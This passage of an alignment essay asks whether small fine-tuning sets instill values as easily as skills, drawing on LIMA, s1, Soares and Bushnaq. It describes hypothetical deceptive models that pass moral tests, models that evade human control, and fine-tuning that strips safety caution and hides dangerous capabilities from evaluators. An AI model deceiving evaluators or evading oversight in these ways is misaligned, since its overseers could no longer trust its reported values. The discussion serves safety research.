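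Ye and colleagues open their paper with the contrast that this argument attacks. They write that earlier work had matched models to users' preferences with relatively little data, while most researchers believed that teaching a model to reason took vastly more. They even suggest that, under the conditions of the LIMO hypothesis, very few examples could activate any sophisticated reasoning capability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* cites LIMA and LIMO side by side as the same kind of evidence.

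Ye and colleagues' suggestion goes well beyond the evidence. For instance, a thousand reasoning examples lowered a Qwen model's coding score. *Continually self-improving AI* makes a different, stronger claim, that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability that pretraining never supplied. If "elicit" means bringing out what is already there, this is true by definition. If the claim is that later training can't add anything, the fact that models have learned through reinforcement learning to solve puzzles they had failed on every attempt is evidence against it. The challenge to the asymmetry needs neither claim, because one difficult skill that responds to a small training set is enough to show that this isn't unique to values.

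### How far s1 should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a result should move someone between two hypotheses. Let V be "values are special", meaning that a small set can instill values but a difficult skill takes a large one. Let L be "anything latent is cheap", meaning that a small set can bring out either. After a result E, the odds between them are

P(V | E) / P(L | E) = P(V) / P(L) × P(E | V) / P(E | L)

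The odds therefore change only if the result is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. All the probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Values are special | Anything latent is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before LIMA | 75% | 25% |
| Chance that LIMA succeeds | 80% | 80% |
| Probability after LIMA | 75% | 25% |
| Chance that s1 succeeds | 10% | 60% |
| Probability after s1 | 33% | 67% |

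LIMA doesn't change the odds, because both hypotheses predicted it equally well. Doubts about the quality of its evidence, like those in *MetaAI*, matter little here, since they lower both 80% figures equally. But s1 was six times as likely under "anything latent is cheap" as under "values are special", which moves the odds from three to one for "values are special" to two to one against it.

LIMO adds little evidence beyond s1 because it used the same starting model and the same kind of reasoning trace. Anyone who had seen s1 succeed should have expected LIMO to succeed under either hypothesis. If its chance of success was then 70% under "values are special" and 80% under the alternative, its success lowers the probability that values are special only from 33% to 30%.

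The answer depends heavily on the 10% probability assigned to s1's success if values are special. Someone who thinks that the Gemini traces passed on a good deal of skill, or that the Qwen model had seen some of the test problems, would assign a higher probability. Raising it to 30% still leaves "values are special" more likely, at 60%.

The two hypotheses also leave out a third possibility, that a small set works for anything latent but values need even fewer examples. Suppose this gets half of the 25% that "anything latent is cheap" had at the start. It predicts s1's success just as well as the hypothesis that values and skills need equally few examples, so s1's success doesn't favor either, and all three end up at one third. The result therefore weakens the claim that a small set works only for values, which drops from 75% to 33%, much more than the broader claim that values need fewer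 examples than skills, which drops from 87.5% to 67%.

### "Only values are cheap"

Someone could defend this version by arguing that s1's skill took more than a thousand examples to instill. Qwen's developers had already pretrained it on a great deal of mathematics, the reasoning traces came from Gemini, and AIME scores keep rising well past a thousand examples. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews the research on LIMA's hypothesis and reaches a similar view, that much of what alignment training changes lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, which prompts or well-chosen data can alter, but that reasoning may be less superficial.

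*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* also supports this. In experiments on a one-billion-parameter base model, minimal supervised fine-tuning was enough to teach the form of a reasoned answer, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning itself. On this view, a thousand examples teach a model how to lay out its reasoning, and the skill must come from elsewhere.

LIMA had hidden inputs too, so a defender of the claim can't count them against s1 alone. LIMA is itself a counterexample, because adding a few conversations to its training improved its ability to sustain a discussion, which is a skill. So values are not the only thing that a few examples can instill.

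### "Values are cheap"

Without the word "only", the claim makes no comparison with skills, so s1's results could not contradict it. It needs its own evidence, and the best argument for it is Millidge's point that judging is easier than generating.

A good judge can improve a model's behaviour without further training. Suppose a model writes a good response one time in ten and can reliably recognise good responses. If it writes 20 drafts, at least one will be good about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), and the model can pick it out. The same method works in mathematics with an answer checker, but for values the model might be able to do the checking itself, since it learned to judge conduct from human text.

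Millidge's caveat about heavy optimization also applies to this example. Suppose that one draft in a hundred is a bad response that the judge mistakenly rates above every good one. The highest-rated of 20 drafts will be a bad response 18% of the time, and the highest-rated of 500 will be one 99% of the time. So a fairly accurate judge is enough for light use, but a system that searches hard for high ratings needs a much more accurate one.

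The main answer to Millidge is the one critics gave Belrose and Pope, that a system can judge well without being moved by its judgments. Nate Soares makes this case in his essay on the "sharp left turn", his term for the point at which an AI's abilities start to work far outside its training but its alignment does not. He imagines developers who train a system on moral dilemmas, find that it answers them as well as any other kind of question, and conclude that alignment was easy. Soares expects systems to pass such tests and doesn't find this reassuring. He writes that chimps follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this is no reason to think enhanced chimps would be more likely than enhanced squirrels to give up their hunger drive once they understood evolution.

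A capable model with any goals could probably learn from a handful of examples to say that it is a nice chatbot and would never harm anyone, so hardly anyone would accept this as evidence about its goals. Fitting a thousand varied examples is much better evidence because it takes more than repeating a sentence, though a deceptive model could still do it.

Soares concedes that he expects most of the early evidence to look as it does now, so sceptics of his view may stay sceptical until it is too late. That makes it hard for either side to learn anything from tests of moral knowledge. Tests of action are more useful, and they give the claim some support, because Anthropic's small set of advice chats also improved how its model acted. Connecting a model's judgment to its conduct may therefore take little data, at least in a model that has already had a lot of safety training.

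So values take little training to instill if having them means judging well and behaving well when asked familiar kinds of questions. Whether it also takes little training to get a model to act on them under pressure is still an open question.

### "Values are cheaper than comparable skills"

The best evidence for this version comes from research that applied one method to both. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as what a model can acquire by restyling its tokens, without changing how it understands the dependencies between them. The researchers gave models only this kind of knowledge and compared them with fully aligned models. Superficial knowledge accounted for a significant part of alignment, particularly in tests of safety and avoiding toxic language. Tasks that required reasoning or understanding context still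 relied on deeper knowledge.

They could also extract this knowledge from a small model and use it to align a larger one, or to restore the alignment of a compromised model, without reducing its performance. A layer of safety that can be moved between models like this must be fairly simple, and it would be surprising if anyone could transfer skill at contest mathematics from a small model to a large one the same way.

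The safety tests measure different skills. Avoiding toxic language is largely a matter of choosing different words, so restyling should be enough for it. Telling dangerous requests from harmless ones that look similar requires an understanding of context, which superficial knowledge didn't supply. The experiment is good evidence that simpler values, such as avoiding toxic language, are easier to instill than reasoning. It may also be evidence that values requiring an understanding of context are about as hard to instill as reasoning.

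Choosing a comparable skill is just as hard, because the result depends on which skill and value are compared, and nobody has measured program lengths for a moral task.

If the ease of bringing out an ability depends on how much of it pretraining supplied, the asymmetry between values and reasoning can also change from one generation of models to the next. Ye and colleagues partly explain the two-year gap between LIMA and LIMO this way. They report that Llama 2 trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. They say LIMA could rely on ordinary text, which has always been full of people discussing how to behave. Values may have been easier to bring out than mathematics in 2023 because the text that developers used then contained so much more about them. Developers have since added mathematics, and they could also add documents about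 conduct, as researchers at Anthropic did, so the difference depends partly on what developers choose to include.

s1 doesn't rule out this version, since a model could learn both reasoning and values with little training and still need less for values. This version is plausible for refusals and good manners, but there isn't enough evidence to say whether it holds for values in general.

### "Values come whole from human text, and superhuman skills don't"

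Human writing could contain everything a model needs to know about what people value, because people are the authority on that, but it can't contain a skill that no person has. A developer who wants a model to surpass every human mathematician has to let it practise, which takes far more than a thousand examples, while the number of examples needed to instill values stays the same. s1 and LIMO don't test this case, because AIME problems are well within human ability and pretraining text contains worked solutions to many like them.

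The part about skills is well supported, since reinforcement learning has given models some abilities they never showed before. According to the LessWrong discussion *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, simulating smarter characters, or personas, was the easiest way to improve a language model's performance up to about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Reasoning models have since done better with fewer parameters.

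The same discussion undermines the part about values. On the persona theory, the language model has no values of its own. It has absorbed personas with all sorts of values, and training can easily shift its default persona among those found in the text. Human text therefore supplies whole sets of values, but it supplies cruel ones as readily as kind ones, and a developer still has to pick one out precisely. A few facts can pick out Hitler, but they would be a poor way to pick out a character no one has written about at length.

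Human text also hardly covers some questions. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training AI systems on decisions such as whether to evade human control, how to run the world if the chance arises, and how to think about themselves and their goals. People have written a lot of fiction about machines in these positions, but no human has had to make such decisions as a machine. The training set would include more kinds of decisions in more contexts, because broader training usually helps neural networks generalize. The paper also warns that the training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

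Long reinforcement learning might also change the character that a model learned from text. If the stage of training that gives a model most of its ability also does most to shape its goals, a system that becomes superhuman through reinforcement learning may not keep the values it learned from text. The evidence so far is somewhat encouraging, since the benefits of Anthropic's training on its constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, but nobody knows whether they would last through far more of it.

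### Flaws in training

Arguments over the asymmetry claim are usually about how much training it takes to instill values. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, thinks this is the wrong thing to argue about. In an August 2026 post, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, he says that some special ingredient probably lets a learner generalize well from little data, but that by default it helps only with capabilities.

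His first reason is that almost any training improves general ability, even if the training is flawed. If developers mean to train a model to memorize weather data and accidentally give it the Spanish Wikipedia, it will be worse at weather than they hoped, but it will still know more and be smarter than before. Flawed training doesn't improve values in the same way. If human raters slightly prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, training will favour agreeableness.

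Bushnaq adds that a model with good values might not get the highest score. It might spend effort wondering whether solving endless mathematics problems is the best use of its time, and so score lower than a model that has a stranger goal but concentrates entirely on the problems. Developers could then select against the values they want without noticing, even on the training data.

His second reason is that capable systems notice and fix their own errors of skill. He imagines a model that has learned from a quirk in its data that answers to logarithm problems usually start with a 2. When it uses this habit on a real task, some code fails to run or a simulation of a suspension bridge gives absurd results. It traces the failure to the habit and ignores it next time. Now suppose a model has learned to value being nice and also to make people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice both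 desires, but no failed calculation shows that one of them is a mistake. Which desire it drops, if either, depends on what it already wants.

Bushnaq draws a parallel with human evolution. Adrenaline helped people escape from tigers but hurts them in mathematics tests, so they try to stay calm. Evolution also gave people a desire for sex because it led to children, but when they invented contraception they felt no need to correct that desire. Soares makes the same point by saying that many kinds of training pull a system into the same well of accurate and useful thinking. What the system uses that thinking for can vary freely, and no comparable well pulls it towards what people want.

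The small training sets give Bushnaq's view some unexpected support. Many of the solutions in s1K were wrong, and a Claude model judged only 63.0% of those in s1.1's training set correct, yet models trained on either set learned to reason well. The poisoned recipes, by contrast, corrupted a model's advice on subjects well beyond cooking. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the recipes were wrong in a consistent way while the mathematical mistakes were mostly scattered. But the same difference exists in practice, since mistakes in mathematics are usually scattered and bias among raters is usually consistent.

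### Replies to the argument about flaws

One reply, close to Pope's, is that fine-tuning only has to connect values the model already knows about to its behavior, so the model doesn't have to learn those values from flawed examples. If so, the number of examples matters after all, mainly because people can check a small set rather than because of computing costs. At five minutes each, reading a thousand examples takes about 83 hours, while reading a million would take one person about 40 working years. A developer who needs only a thousand can check them for the kind of bias that worries Bushnaq.

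Another reply is that the argument proves too much. Anyone who rejected every method that relies on generalizing to new cases would have predicted that neural networks don't work at all. Networks learned to predict text from enough good examples, so perhaps they could learn values the same way. Bushnaq can answer that a text prediction can be checked exactly against the next word, while there is no exact measure of good values.

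Some misbehaviour comes from a lack of skill. A model that breaks a rule because it can't tell which of two instructions takes priority should do better as it becomes more capable, or as soon as someone makes the priority clear. The second reason therefore applies only when the model understands what people want but pursues a different goal.

One reply in the discussion around *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* is that if capabilities grow fairly smoothly, developers gain experience with each generation of models and can fill any gaps they find in the training data or the model spec before the next. People then supply the correction even if the model doesn't. The person who makes this argument is optimistic overall but admits that a big algorithmic advance could upset it, especially if AI systems were improving themselves without human involvement. Soares grants that people who can foresee a difficulty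 and adjust their training have a better chance than natural selection did.

The idea that training selects against good values has the weakest evidence, since OpenAI rewarded good behaviour with no measured loss of skill. A conflict might still appear in longer training with more freedom to cheat. The argument about self-correction is harder to answer. It matters little while developers can test a model and retrain it, but it matters more as a system works for long periods without anyone checking its goals.

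If Bushnaq is right about that, values could take few examples to instill and still be the harder problem. A thousand examples might give a model nearly the right values, but the remaining error would persist, whereas a model with nearly the right mathematics can keep improving.

### Skills that tests miss

A model's skills are also easy to underestimate when a small amount of fine-tuning can elicit them. An evaluator who tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on AIME 2024 could not have predicted from its score that Muennighoff and colleagues would nearly double that score by fine-tuning the model on a thousand examples.

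Contest mathematics is harmless, but small fine-tuning sets could also bring out skills that evaluators test because they are dangerous. Ye and colleagues name planning and creative problem-solving as abilities that might respond in the same way once the conditions are right. An evaluator can check for this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a few hundred good examples of the skill and testing that copy too. A run like s1's takes about 7 chip-hours, so this is practical for many skills. The check matters most when a developer plans to publish the model's weights, because anyone could then do the same fine-tuning.

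Success with a thousand examples shows that a model needs little training to display an ability, but failure is much weaker evidence about what the model can do. For example, an evaluator who trained the s1 team's starting model only on Claude 3.7's traces would have underestimated it. In coding, results from a thousand examples would have suggested that training only hurt performance, although far larger sets improved it.

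Tests of a model's values can mislead in the same way, because training on reasoning traces can remove much of the model's caution. The evaluator therefore needs to repeat both the safety tests and the skill tests on the fine-tuned copy.
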